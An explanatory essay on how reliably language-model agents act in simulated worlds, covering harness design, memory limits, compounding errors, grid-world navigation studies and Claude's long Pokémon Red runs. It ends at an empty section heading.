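# Can language models act reliably in simulated worlds without step-by-step guidance, and what does that say about near-term AI agents?

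## What acting in a simulated world asks of a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text, and in recent systems images as well, and produces the words that should follow. Most people know these models as chat services, but developers also use them to build agents. In an agent, a surrounding program turns the model's output into an action (such as a line of code, a mouse click or a button press), carries it out and returns the result. The model then chooses the next action.

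Agents can be tested in simulated worlds, which are software environments with their own state and rules. Some are grid worlds, made of cells that the model usually receives as text or characters. Others are sprite environments, which show small two-dimensional images like those in a Game Boy game. The best-known example is Pokémon Red, which Anthropic's model Claude plays on a live stream.

People run these tests because a model that answers single questions well may still fail to carry one goal through thousands of actions. David Hershey, who leads the Claude stream, gives roughly this reason in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, where he says he wanted to see how the model copes with working over a very long period. Graham Neubig, a language-technology researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Mint that ordinary benchmarks grade a model's answers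 to separate questions, whereas a long game shows its decisions and its progress toward one goal. He thinks the game is closer to the work that users now hand to AI.

Language models can fail at a long task even when each step is easy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models were given both the knowledge and the plan they needed, and all but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. These models answered without writing out any reasoning. Reasoning helps a great deal, and GPT-5, when allowed to reason first, could add more than 2,000 numbers in a single turn. *LEAD* (2026), a study of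 long puzzles, also attributes failures more to execution than to planning. The running-total task is a limited test of acting in a simulated world, since nothing in it is hidden or moves.

### The loop, and why it outgrows the model's memory

Every agent in a simulated world repeats the same loop. The harness, which is the program around the model, sends an observation, such as a screenshot, a block of characters or a few lines of text. The model chooses an action, the harness carries it out, the world changes by its own rules, and the harness sends a new observation. One decision is one step, but a step may contain several button presses, so step counts from different harnesses are not directly comparable. The model receives no information between observations. If it sends four presses in one step and the second runs the character into a tree, it has to infer the collision from the next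 observation.

Each turn of the loop adds text or images to the history, but a model can consider only a limited amount at once. This limit, called its context window, is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *Claude’s extended thinking* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Anthropic's model kept playing Pokémon through tens of thousands of interactions. If each interaction added just 1,000 tokens, 20,000 interactions would add 20 million tokens, a hundred times the capacity of a 200,000-token window.

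*Context engineering* (He, 2026) shows the overflow on a smaller scale. An agent had to compare eight review articles of about 41,000 tokens each, and its context grew to 335,279 tokens. A model with a 200,000-token window would have stopped after the third turn, before writing the comparison. A larger window lets the run continue, but recall of early material tends to get worse as the window fills.

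The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model writes a short summary of the history and the run continues from the summary alone. In He's demonstration, a summary of about 2,800 tokens replaced everything the agent had read so far. He searched it for six details and found all three central facts but none of the three obscure table entries. Six probes of one summary are too few to count as a measurement, but the pattern is what one would expect. Losing obscure details can hurt in a game, because a player may need to remember which floor tile springs a trap when crossing the room again. He also describes a gentler remedy, which deletes old tool results and keeps the rest. This works well for documents because the agent can reopen the file, but a player who has forgotten a room has to walk back to it.

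### A key, a door and 25 cells

A small example shows the burden on memory. In the map below, A is the agent, K a key, D a locked door, # a wall and a dot an open cell. The agent must find the key and open the door. It sees only the 3 × 3 square of cells around itself, never the whole map, and receives no coordinates.

```
         col 1   2   3   4   5
row 1        D   #   #   #   #
row 2        .   #   .   #   #
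row 3        A   .   .   #   .
row 4        #   #   .   .   .
row 5        #   #   #   .   K
```

A sensible run takes 19 decisions.

| Steps | What happens | What the agent needs to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | It moves north, sees the door and tries it | Where the door is, and that it needs a key |
| 3–5 | It goes back south, then two cells east, to a fork | Its own position, and two untried branches |
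| 6–7 | It looks north, finds a dead end and returns | That the north branch is empty |
| 8–11 | It goes south and east, sees the key and takes it | That it holds the key, and the way back |
| 12–18 | It walks back toward the door | Where it is along that route |
| 19 | It opens the door | Nothing more |

The door drops out of view at step 3 and reappears only at step 18. Until then, the fact "locked door, two cells north of the start" has to be stored in at least one of three places. It can stay in the model's context, as long as the old observation is still in the window and the model attends to it. It can be in notes that the model wrote and will read again. Or the harness can store it by marking each cell on a map as the agent passes and showing the model that map at every step.

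The agent's own position is easier to get wrong. Without coordinates, the model has to keep count of its moves, much like the running total that Sinha and colleagues used. If it tries to go east from the fork, hits the wall and counts the move anyway, every location it works out afterwards will be off by one. A harness that prints "column 3, row 3" removes this problem, but it also removes much of what the test was measuring.

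Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, built a similar but larger and harsher game, in which moves sometimes fail and hazards spread. Their harness gives the model the goal, a local view, the step number, remaining energy, keys collected, the score, the available actions, a short history of past actions, and a log of whether each move succeeded. It doesn't reveal the full map or the hidden rules, so the model has to work out the layout itself.

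### What a harness can contribute

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness as a system outside the model that is meant to give it exactly the context it needs at every step. That definition is a little narrow for games, because the harness also presses the buttons, and some harnesses determine in advance what the model can think about.

In a harness, external bookkeeping covers all records kept outside the context window, such as notes, maps, inventories and lists of goals, whether the model or the harness writes them. The process manager is the part of the harness that decides what to ask the model next, by splitting the task, ordering the steps, checking results or triggering retries. In *PokéAI*, Liu, Sui and colleagues (2025) designed a process manager for Pokémon Red in which a planning agent sets a task, an execution agent attempts it, and a critique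 agent judges the outcome before control returns to the planner. They had built and tested only a battle module, which won 80.8% of its fights over 50 wild encounters.

The help that a harness or its developer gives can be put in rough order, from least to most.

1. The model's own notes. The harness supplies an empty file and the model decides what goes into it. A wrong note stays wrong until the model corrects it.
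2. State text. The harness reads facts such as coordinates or party health from the game's memory and gives them to the model in words. Hershey added something of this kind because Claude misread the screen.
3. Navigation tools. These include a map that fills itself in and a pathfinder that returns a route. With both, steps 12 to 18 of the example shrink to the single decision to go back to the door.
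4. A critic model. A second model reviews the acting model's moves or notes and advises it, for instance by pointing out that it has visited the same dead end five times.
5. A menu of legal options. A list of every action in the game gives little away. A list of the actions that will work now tells the agent at the fork that east is a wall, and a menu that offers "fetch the key" has done the planning as well.
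6. Human changes during the run. A developer watches the agent get stuck, then rewrites the instructions or adds a tool, and the run goes on.

The order is only rough (a good pathfinder may help more than a poor critic), and harnesses mix the items freely. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reprints the official description of the harness that Google's model Gemini used to play Pokémon Blue. It had state text, a map that filled itself in, a pathfinder, and a critic that stepped in every 25 turns. The pathfinder was a copy of Gemini with a specialised prompt. It is debatable whether its routes count as the model's work or the harness's, because the same model did the reasoning, but an engineer had decided to treat routes as a separate problem and had written the instructions for solving it.

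When a harness adds several kinds of help at once, it is hard to tell which one affected the score. *GlyphBench* (2026) compares two harnesses on Craftax, a survival game given as text characters. One lets the conversation grow, while the other adds a scratchpad, a database of landmarks, a longer game guide and strategic advice for the current floor. A difference in score could therefore come from better memory or better advice. *NavGPT-3* (2026) has a cleaner design, in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each navigated the same 100 episodes under the same limits, and only the tools and the prompt text describing them changed. Mapping tools gave the models a much fuller picture of the space than the current view did, and a backtracking tool let them use that picture far more efficiently. Research on games would benefit from more comparisons like this.

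With enough guidance, a game no longer tests whether a model can act on its own. Hershey told Engadget that he could have programmed a route through the whole game for Claude to follow, but that this would have measured only how well Claude follows rigid instructions, which he already knew it did well.

### Once, reliably, unaided

"The model beat the game" may mean that it beat the game once, that it beats it reliably, or that it beat it without help. People often confuse these claims, but evidence for one can be almost no evidence for another.

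An agent that succeeds once at a task may not be reliable, where reliability is the share of repeated attempts that succeed under fixed conditions. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 70% of the time. Over three attempts, it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.3³) and a 34.3% chance of succeeding every time (0.7³). Researchers call the first quantity pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. A demonstration that shows the best of several runs reflects something like pass@k, while an employer mostly cares about pass^k.

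Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. They gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of individual attempts, and it succeeded all 20 times on 47.53% of the tasks. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the tasks but all 20 times on 10.93%.

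If Opus had had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of them (0.665²⁰). It did so on nearly half, so its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. It practically always gets many tasks right and often gets others wrong. An average success rate therefore reveals little about how reliably an agent can do any particular task, and testing that requires repeating the task. A full playthrough of a game can take an agent weeks, which makes 20 repeats expensive and a single success tempting to quote.

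Getting the same result each time isn't enough to make an agent reliable either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the term outcome consistency for succeeding or failing in the same way on repeated attempts, so an agent that always gets stuck in the first cave is perfectly consistent.

A model can't press a button without a harness, so success without help is always a matter of degree, which depends on how far down the list of six the help went. By January 2026 GPT and Gemini had both finished an original Pokémon game and Claude had not, but Mint warned that the difference may have had more to do with the harnesses than with the models. Models also get some help from memorised knowledge, meaning facts about a particular game that they picked up in training. Claude, for example, knew the names of Pokémon Red's gym leaders and the order in which to beat them before it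 started playing.

### How errors add up

Suppose an agent must make t decisions in a row, each correct with probability p, and a single mistake ends the attempt. Its chance of finishing is p^t. That chance is about 37% for 100 decisions at 99% accuracy per decision, and about the same for 1,000 decisions at 99.9%. An agent would complete the 19 decisions of the key-and-door game 83% of the time at 99% accuracy per decision, and 38% of the time at 95%.

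If an agent gets each decision right with probability p, the longest task it can complete with success rate s is ln(s)/ln(p) decisions. For a 50% success rate, that is about 69 decisions when p = 0.99, 693 when p = 0.999 and 6,931 when p = 0.9999. Sinha and colleagues stress that once accuracy is high, an improvement too small to notice on a short test can multiply the length of task an agent completes by ten, although pessimists conclude from the same formula that long tasks are hopeless.

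Both readings depend on assumptions that many games violate, most obviously that a mistake can't be undone. In the example, the detour north at step 6 added only two moves. With no limit on steps, even an agent that moved at random would eventually pick up the key and open the door. Pokémon also lets players recover, since a player whose whole team faints wakes up at a Pokémon Center and carries on. The formula fits much better in a world where mistakes are permanent, such as one where the key breaks in the wrong lock. Where mistakes can be undone, finishing at all is weaker evidence than finishing within a fixed number of steps. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka set such a limit in their grid game and count an episode that uses up its steps as a failure.

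The formula also assumes that errors are independent. But an agent that records the wrong location for the key will keep making bad moves until it doubts its note, so its mistakes come in runs. Its success then depends on how soon it notices the error, which p does not measure.

The value of p may also change during a run. Sinha and colleagues edited the history a model saw to include a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as that share rose, even in some of the largest models that answer without thinking first. But Qwen3 models with thinking switched on held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Errors may therefore make further errors more likely in one kind of model but not in another.

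Outside games, the research organisation METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete, defining length as the time a skilled human needs. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that METR's results fit a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. He took this as a hint that the agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. After a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord concluded instead that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

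Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that METR's curve can't establish this. If an agent fails half the time in each hour on one sort of task and never fails on another, then over an even mix, 25% of attempts fail in the first hour and about 17% of the survivors fail in the second. The overall failure rate falls even though the rate on each task is constant. Ord had raised this possibility himself in a footnote. Repeated runs of the same task can help, because they share its difficulty. When Zhao used them, the results for five frontier models in an older METR release counted against a flat or falling failure rate. In the newer release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Both results rest on assumptions that can't be checked with the data.

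The direction is therefore unsettled. Zhao thinks settling it will take experiments on the same task at several lengths. Grid worlds are well suited to something close to that, because an experimenter can enlarge the board while keeping the rules the same.

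## Small text grid worlds

Studies seem to disagree about whether language models can navigate a small grid they can only partly see. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used only fully visible grids, partly because agents had done badly in partly hidden ones, where even frontier models (the strongest available) backtracked for no reason. Two months later, another team reported that two models had solved every partly hidden map in its test. Such studies use different models, and they also differ in how much record-keeping they leave to the model, which matters a good deal.

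### One move at a time

In an easy version of the task, the harness keeps the map and the model only chooses moves. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) tested nine models on a grid of 19 × 21 characters, with W for a wall and a question mark for any unseen cell. The models could not write code or use tools. On each turn, a model received the current and previous maps and answered up, down, left or right. Each move revealed the 5 × 5 square around the agent. The harness kept every revealed cell on the map and marked the agent's position, so the model never had to count its own moves. But the map did not show where the agent had walked, so the model had to notice for itself when it was going in circles. Sandfuchs and colleagues left out a longer history because it had made looping worse.

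In one task the agent had to reach a goal shown on the map from the start, and in the other it had to reveal the whole map. The agent had 400 steps for each task. The easy map had a single barrier, the medium one had an S-shaped channel with several dead-end bays, and the hard one was a nearly symmetrical maze. The table gives the results for prompts with five worked examples of moves. The middle columns show how often the agent reached the goal and, in brackets, the average number of steps in its successful attempts.

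| Model | Easy map | Medium map | Hard map | Share of hard map revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% (26) | 100% (44) | 100% (32) | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% (28) | 100% (46) | 100% (40) | 45% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% (28) | 0% | 100% (50) | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% (160) | 8% (183) | 54% (123) | 52% |
| QwQ-32B | 8% (195) | 31% (122) | 15% (114) | 42% |
| Mistral Large | 23% (149) | 0% | 15% (168) | 41% |
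| Gemma 3 27B | 100% (37) | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% (91) | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% (93) | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Random moves | 8% (282) | 3% (316) | 8% (283) | 36% |
| Shortest path | 26 steps | 25 steps | 24 steps | |

GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, reached the goal every time on all three maps. Several other models did no better than an agent that moved at random. Two models revealed less of the hard map than the random agent did, and that number rose to five without the worked examples. The weaker models favoured up and right, so they got stuck in corners with walls above and to the right, sometimes repeating the same moves more than 100 times. An agent that moves at random eventually gets out of such a corner.

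The results of Sandfuchs and colleagues don't quite support their conclusion that reasoning models, which developers train to think before they answer, navigate reliably. Two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, never succeeded in much more than half of their attempts on any map. Only the three OpenAI models did well, and Sandfuchs and colleagues think it plausible that their training included similar tasks. Even GPT-5-mini never reached the goal on the medium map, although it solved the hard map every time and revealed all of the medium map when its task was to explore it.

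The perfect scores also rest on few attempts. The study lists 13 per setting, and an agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed 13 times in a row about 5% of the time. Some settings must have had a different number, because two of the results are 30.00%, which isn't possible with 13 attempts. The maps also never changed, so the scores measure how reliably the models solve three particular mazes.

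GPT-5 took 44 steps on the medium map, where the shortest path is 25. The gap is hard to interpret because knowing the shortest path requires seeing the whole map, and GPT-5 had only a partial view. Comparing it with an ordinary search program that has the same view would be fairer, but the study didn't include that comparison.

### Failing to search and failing to use what was found

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, built a game that separates two reasons an agent may run out of steps. It may never have found what it needed, or it may have found it and not gone back. The game resembles the key-and-door game, but the agent sees only the cell it stands on and the directions in which it can move. It can activate some items on the map only after activating others. The items have random names such as D7UX, so a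 model can't guess the order from general knowledge. The harness supplies the agent's coordinates at each step, and the model has to get everything else from the history of the run.

Park and colleagues judge each move by what the agent could usefully have done then. If the agent knows of no item that is ready to activate, it should explore. If the goal is ready, it should go there. If some other item is ready and unvisited cells remain, it can either go to that item or explore. A move that brings the agent no closer to any useful cell counts as an error. By this rule, the dead-end detour at step 6 of the key-and-door game was not an error, because it was reasonable to look in an untried cell, but walking away from the door while holding the key would be an error.

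The rule misses an agent that steps back and forth forever halfway between two useful cells, because every step brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore also compute a "stale score", S = c + e + n, and reset it whenever the agent makes progress. The term c is the number of separate loops in the agent's path, e counts its crossings between the same two cells after the second, and n counts its visits to the same cell after the second. When there is more than one useful cell, any move that raises S is an error. For example, an agent that paces a corridor it already knows, going one cell up, back, one cell down and back, makes its first error on the fourth step, when it reaches the middle cell for the third time.

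The experiment covered 13 models, with 27 episodes for each version of the prompt and a limit of three steps per open cell. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a 100% success rate. Across the models, the rate of exploration errors strongly predicted success (R² = 0.947, on a logarithmic scale), while the rate of exploitation errors, meaning failures to use what the agent had found, barely predicted it (R² = 0.006). This is partly due to how the game works. An agent that wanders without finding anything both accumulates exploration errors and runs out of steps, and an agent that never finds an item has few chances to misuse it.

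Their test of memory is more informative. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 17 of 27 episodes (63.0%) and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 14 (51.9%). Park and colleagues then added a simple program that listed, at every turn, the cells visited, the reachable cells not yet visited, the obstacles, the items found with their requirements, and the items ready to activate. The model could have worked out everything on the list from the history it already had, yet successes rose to 25 (92.6%) for GPT-4.1 and 24 (88.9%) for Flash Lite. The average length of GPT-4.1's successful runs also fell, from 92.5 steps to 66.1.

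So these models could usually choose sensible moves once a program kept the records. But the program did a little more than that, because "ready to activate" and "within reach but not yet visited" are conclusions drawn from the records, and together they name nearly every place worth going. The list therefore gave more help than a map that fills itself in, but less than a menu of useful options. GPT-4.1 got part of the improvement from a much smaller intervention. According to the study's project page, a short instruction to prioritise exploring raised its success from 63% to 80%.

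Park and colleagues also restored meaningful names in four maps about cooking pasta. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 15% of 20 episodes with random names and in 45% with meaningful ones. Flash Lite scored 25% with both. Commercial games are full of meaningful names, so a model may do better in them than its skill at searching would suggest.

### Hidden rules, noise and a changing map

Models much stronger than GPT-4.1 struggle when the grid itself is unreliable. In Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's game, the agent must collect three keys to open the door. Each cell in view has up to a 20% chance of appearing as something else. Up to 10% of moves fail at random, and hazards spread. Every 25 steps the "weather" may change how reliable movement is, and every 50 steps the agent jumps to another part of the map. After 100 steps the agent's abilities change, so that moves fail more often or sensing uses more energy.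 The agent can use energy to see further or to resolve a hidden cell. It can also try "rule tiles", which turn into a key, a hazard or nothing, according to hidden rules.

The table shows the share of games that each model won, out of 50 at each board size.

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
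| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B (without thinking) | 2% | 0% | 0% |

No model won more than half its games at any size. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka describe a large gap between solving the task in clean conditions and solving it under these conditions, but the size of the gap is unknown because they give no overall success rate for the undisturbed game.

Some of the shortfall may be bad luck. By default the map holds only two keys, so the third has to come from a rule tile or a hidden cell. Each of the two rule tiles has a 50% chance of becoming a key if the agent has plenty of energy. Even an agent that used both perfectly would get no key from them in a quarter of its games. It would then depend on the hidden cells, and some maps have few of them. Without a score for perfect play or for a human player, it is hard to tell how far a score of 50% is below the best possible.

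Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also switched off every disturbance but one and varied its strength, and some of the results look paradoxical. GPT-5.2 won almost every game when the harness moved it to another part of the map every 10 steps, and a moderate amount of noise seemed to help both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that disruption can act as free exploration. That is possible, but each result rests on five games, and a model with an even chance of winning each game would win at least four of the five 19% of the time. With four models and many settings, a few such flukes are likely. Even the main table is noisy (with 50 games, the standard error is about 7 percentage points), so the changes in ranking from one board size to the next may be due to chance.

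The three board sizes allow a rough check on how errors add up. GPT-5.2's winning games took 35.1 steps on average on the smallest board and 85.2 on the largest. If it failed at a constant rate per step, winning 48% of games on the small board would imply winning about 17% on the large one (0.48 raised to the power 85.2/35.1). It won 26%, and the same calculation also underestimates the other three frontier models. Perhaps agents fail less often per step as a game goes on. But if a quarter of games on every board size are unwinnable for lack of a third key, a constant failure rate in the rest predicts 25% for GPT-5.2 and comes within about three points of the actual win rates for both Gemini models. Zhao warned about this kind of mixture in METR's data. The calculation is crude because it takes step counts only from games the agent won.

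The frontier models spent energy on sensing in the first few steps and then mostly moved, with GPT-5 mini sensing the most. Qwen3 spent its early energy trying things out, with little sensing beforehand.

### Planning before moving

All the agents so far query the model for every move. The model can instead plan in advance, by writing out either a whole route or a program that plays for it. *Code-Driven Planning in Grid Worlds with Large Language Models* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Tang and Kejriwal, 2025) tests both approaches. Its method for producing programs is a loop called Iterative Programmatic Planning.

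1. The model reads a description of the task and writes a Python program that takes in a map and returns a list of actions.
2. The harness runs the program on a set of training maps and averages its scores.
3. If the average has risen since the last version, the harness picks the three maps with the worst results and shows them to the model, which revises the program. The new version goes back to step 2.
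4. If the average has not risen, the loop stops.

One study tested six models on MiniGrid, a collection of small grid tasks with keys, doors and boxes, using 1,000 maps for each of three tasks. In the hardest task, Unlock-Pickup, the agent must fetch a box from behind a locked door. The first program OpenAI's o3-mini wrote for this task completed none of the maps, and its revised program completed 84%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 59% to 100%. OpenAI's o1 needed no revisions because its first programs completed every map in all three tasks, while GPT-4o stayed at zero throughout.

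Revision can also make a program worse. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 94% to 85% on Door-Key, another of the three tasks. The revision loop may be the cause, because the published version returns the newest program when it stops, even if the previous one scored higher.

The initial 0% is the score of one program, and a single bug can make a program fail on all 1,000 maps, so the rise to 84% doesn't show that o3-mini went from being unable to plan to planning well. The same model did fairly well on this task without code. On 100 maps, it earned an average reward of 0.48 (out of a maximum of 1) when it reasoned in words and then wrote out the full list of moves, and 0.84 when it planned to a midpoint, saw the updated map and then planned the rest. Its revised program earned 0.78, and a simple greedy program that the researchers supplied as a baseline earned 0.75.

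The loop shows that o3-mini could turn a description of the rules into a program that works on most maps, provided that something else ran the code and returned the failures. This is useful for long tasks because a fixed program always makes the same choice in the same situation. That removes the small chance of a slip at every step and leaves the risk of a mistake in the program. On Unlock-Pickup, the program costs about $0.0008 per map when the cost of writing it is spread over 100 maps, compared with $0.003 for planning in words.

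But the conditions were favourable: the program could see the whole map, every action had a known and certain effect, and there were training maps to practise on. Finding a route under those conditions is a textbook problem, and a model trained on the standard solution can reproduce it. In Park's game the agent has to discover the map as it goes, and in Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's the rules change partway through. A program could be written for those games too, but it would have to choose what to explore and what to infer from its observations, and the MiniGrid results provide no evidence on whether a model can write such a program.

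The results without code are a small test of planning a whole route in advance. On the two simpler tasks, o3-mini scored 0.97 and 0.95 by writing out every move before starting, close to the best scores by any method. Its score fell to 0.48 only on Unlock-Pickup, where a second look at the map halfway through recovered most of the loss. A second look did not help in GRASP, a grid task in which the agent collects energy within 20 steps, where o3-mini scored worse when it planned in two stages (−1.91) than in one (−1.03).

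### Drawing the map or receiving it

Park and colleagues improved a model's play by rearranging facts it already had. Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) studied this effect more widely in *State Design Matters*, keeping each model fixed while changing how the prompt described the situation. The prompt gave either the full history or a running summary of at most 25 tokens, used plain English or a format such as a table of numbers, and came with or without a picture or text map. All the models were open, and the largest were Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They were tested on the Tower of Hanoi (a puzzle about moving disks between pegs), a grid game called Messenger, and five tasks from BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent follows English instructions such as going to an object or picking it up.

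Text maps that the model drew for itself helped more than the other ways of showing the layout. Wong and colleagues asked models to sketch the scene in text characters as part of their reasoning, and they attribute the gain more to the act of drawing than to the information in the finished map. A model has to work out where things are relative to each other to draw a map, but it can skip this when given one. The benefit depends on the model being able to draw the map correctly.

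Self-written summaries had more mixed effects. In Messenger, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 raised its score from 0.53 to the maximum of 1.00 when it used one. Without it, the agent stepped back and forth. In the BabyAI tasks, none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was a drop in Qwen3-VL-32B's success at opening doors, from 80% without a summary to 40% with one, over 10 runs. On the task of placing one object next to another, every model scored at or near zero with or without a summary. Some summaries falsely recorded that the agent had picked up an object, and the agent then stopped early as if the task were complete.

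To measure how much such errors lowered the score, Wong and colleagues had a program supply the exact state of the Tower of Hanoi. The same DeepSeek model scored 0.35 with the full history, 0.49 with its own summary and 0.57 with the program's. The model did better when it was given the record than when it wrote its own, which seems to contradict the finding about maps. I think the two findings are consistent if we distinguish reasoning from storing information.

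Drawing a map makes the model reason about the current scene, while keeping a running summary requires it to preserve facts from one turn to the next, and any mistake in the summary carries into later turns.

Newer models can still gain from a map supplied by the harness. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), agents search a partly hidden canvas using different kinds of records. On the first level, Gemini 3.6 Flash had a revisit rate of 16.3% with the harness's written description of the state and 6.1% with its grid map. GPT-5.6 Terra covered 81.3% of the canvas with the map and 71.0% with its full image history. Claude Fable 5, the most thorough searcher, did slightly better without the map, covering 80.5% of the strokes on the canvas with the written description and 76.8% with the map.

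These comparisons set a supplied map against a description or accumulated old images. None of them includes a map that the model drew itself, so they don't test Wong and colleagues' finding on frontier models. A supplied map also doesn't always prevent wandering. On the second level, GPT-5.6 Terra had the grid map and still took 61.4 moves, with a revisit rate of 46.1%.

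## Claude plays Pokémon Red

A run in the grid games above lasts a few hundred steps at most. Pokémon Red, a Game Boy game from 1996, takes a language model tens of thousands of steps and combines difficulties that the grid studies tested separately. The player sees a small part of a large map, has to remember which routes are open, and learns many rules by trial and error. The aim is to win eight badges from gym leaders, cross a cave called Victory Road, and defeat the Elite Four and the champion. Opening new routes requires particular items and moves, such as Cut, which clears certain trees.

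Hershey began working on the project around June 2024. According to The Information, Claude 3.0 Sonnet could not get past the start of the game. The public stream began in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first model Hershey thought showed some promise. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 became the first Claude model to finish the game. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished the twin game, Pokémon Blue, a year earlier, with more help from its harness.

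The fullest account of the later runs is *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026). A friend of Julian Bradshaw wrote it from watching the stream and from step counts that other viewers posted, and Bradshaw edited it for the forum LessWrong. Bradshaw also followed the project in a series of short posts, starting with *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue* (2025). The table combines figures from both sources.

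| Model | Run began | How far it got | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025, after two shorter runs | 3 badges | Over 200,000 steps, then abandoned |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 3 badges | 54,000 steps in about 380 hours, at Bradshaw's last count |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Victory Road | Roughly 200,000 steps to get there |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Victory Road | About 30,000 steps to get there, then stuck for months |
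| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | Finished | 325 hours |

### What Claude saw and what it could do

At each step, the harness sent Claude a screenshot, with an overlay to help it interpret the pixel art, and text describing the game's state, taken from its memory. Claude reasoned largely in map coordinates. Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI’s intelligence* quotes a message in which Claude reported an opening at y = 10 to 12 in the wall at x = 11. In later runs, the harness also highlighted the tiles Claude could walk on and added small text labels to characters and items. Claude played a modified version of the game with added colour.

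Claude had tools for pressing buttons, moving to a chosen place and editing its notes. Hershey explained the navigation tool in *Claude plays Pokemon* (2025), a talk he gave when he relaunched the stream with Opus 4. He had seen that Claude was bad at getting around outside battles, so he added the tool and told Claude to use it there. Claude did well enough in battles by pressing buttons directly.

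Claude made mistakes when it sent several button presses in one step. When it tried to press A until a conversation ended, it would press too many times and start the conversation again. Once, while a Pokémon was learning a new move, Claude accidentally overwrote a move it needed. Hershey added a line to the prompt warning Claude that it could not see what happened between presses. So although nobody guided Claude step by step, a person had studied its mistakes and written down what to do about them.

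The harness kept changing. In 2025 it included a critic model, another copy of Claude, and limited the number of notes and button presses to prevent mistakes. The prompt contained hints about how to read the graphics and some general advice. By the time of Opus 4.7, Hershey had removed the critic, the hints and much of the advice, and had relaxed the limits. He had also added a tool that enlarged a chosen part of the screen and another that stored full or partial screenshots for Claude to look at later.

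### Three badges, twice

In the early runs, Claude could reason through a battle but got lost in a cave. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent 78 hours of its second run in Mt. Moon, a cave with only a few levels. It walked in loops, tried to talk to trainers it had already beaten, and searched along solid walls for exits. That run ended after 35,000 steps because Claude never worked out that it had to talk to a character named Bill.

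Before the third run, Hershey gave Claude short-term and long-term note files that it could edit and archive. These improved its navigation, but Engadget reports that in Mt. Moon, Claude let all its Pokémon faint to get out, woke up at a Pokémon Center, concluded that it had crossed the cave and deleted all its notes on it. The notes had stored the facts, but Claude misjudged where it was in the game, which more storage would not have prevented.

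*So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* quotes a friend who guessed that one piece of human guidance an hour would have taken Claude ten times further. Nobody has tested this, but the guess fits an agent that needs supervision.

In the same post, Bradshaw judged that Claude played worse than a six-year-old. One commenter objected that people get stuck in similar ways. When he was eight or nine, he couldn't leave the first room of Pokémon Red because he didn't know to stand on the exit carpet and press down. Bradshaw argued that people try new things when they are stuck and learn more from their mistakes. The commenter later agreed that "worse than a nine-year-old" would have been fair, but suggested judging Claude's sight, memory and planning separately. He suspected that its planning was not bad at all and that its visual memory was worse than a young child's.

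Opus 4's play partly supported this view. A player must catch ten species of Pokémon before getting Flash, a move that lights up a dark tunnel. Hershey described how Opus 4 learned of this requirement, spent about 24 hours catching Pokémon without getting distracted, went back for Flash and headed straight for the tunnel. It kept to the plan over some 100 million tokens, far more than its context window could hold. He also said it saw the Game Boy screen about as well as the previous model. Opus 4 got no more badges than 3.7 Sonnet, so counting badges would not have shown the improvement.

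### Better notes

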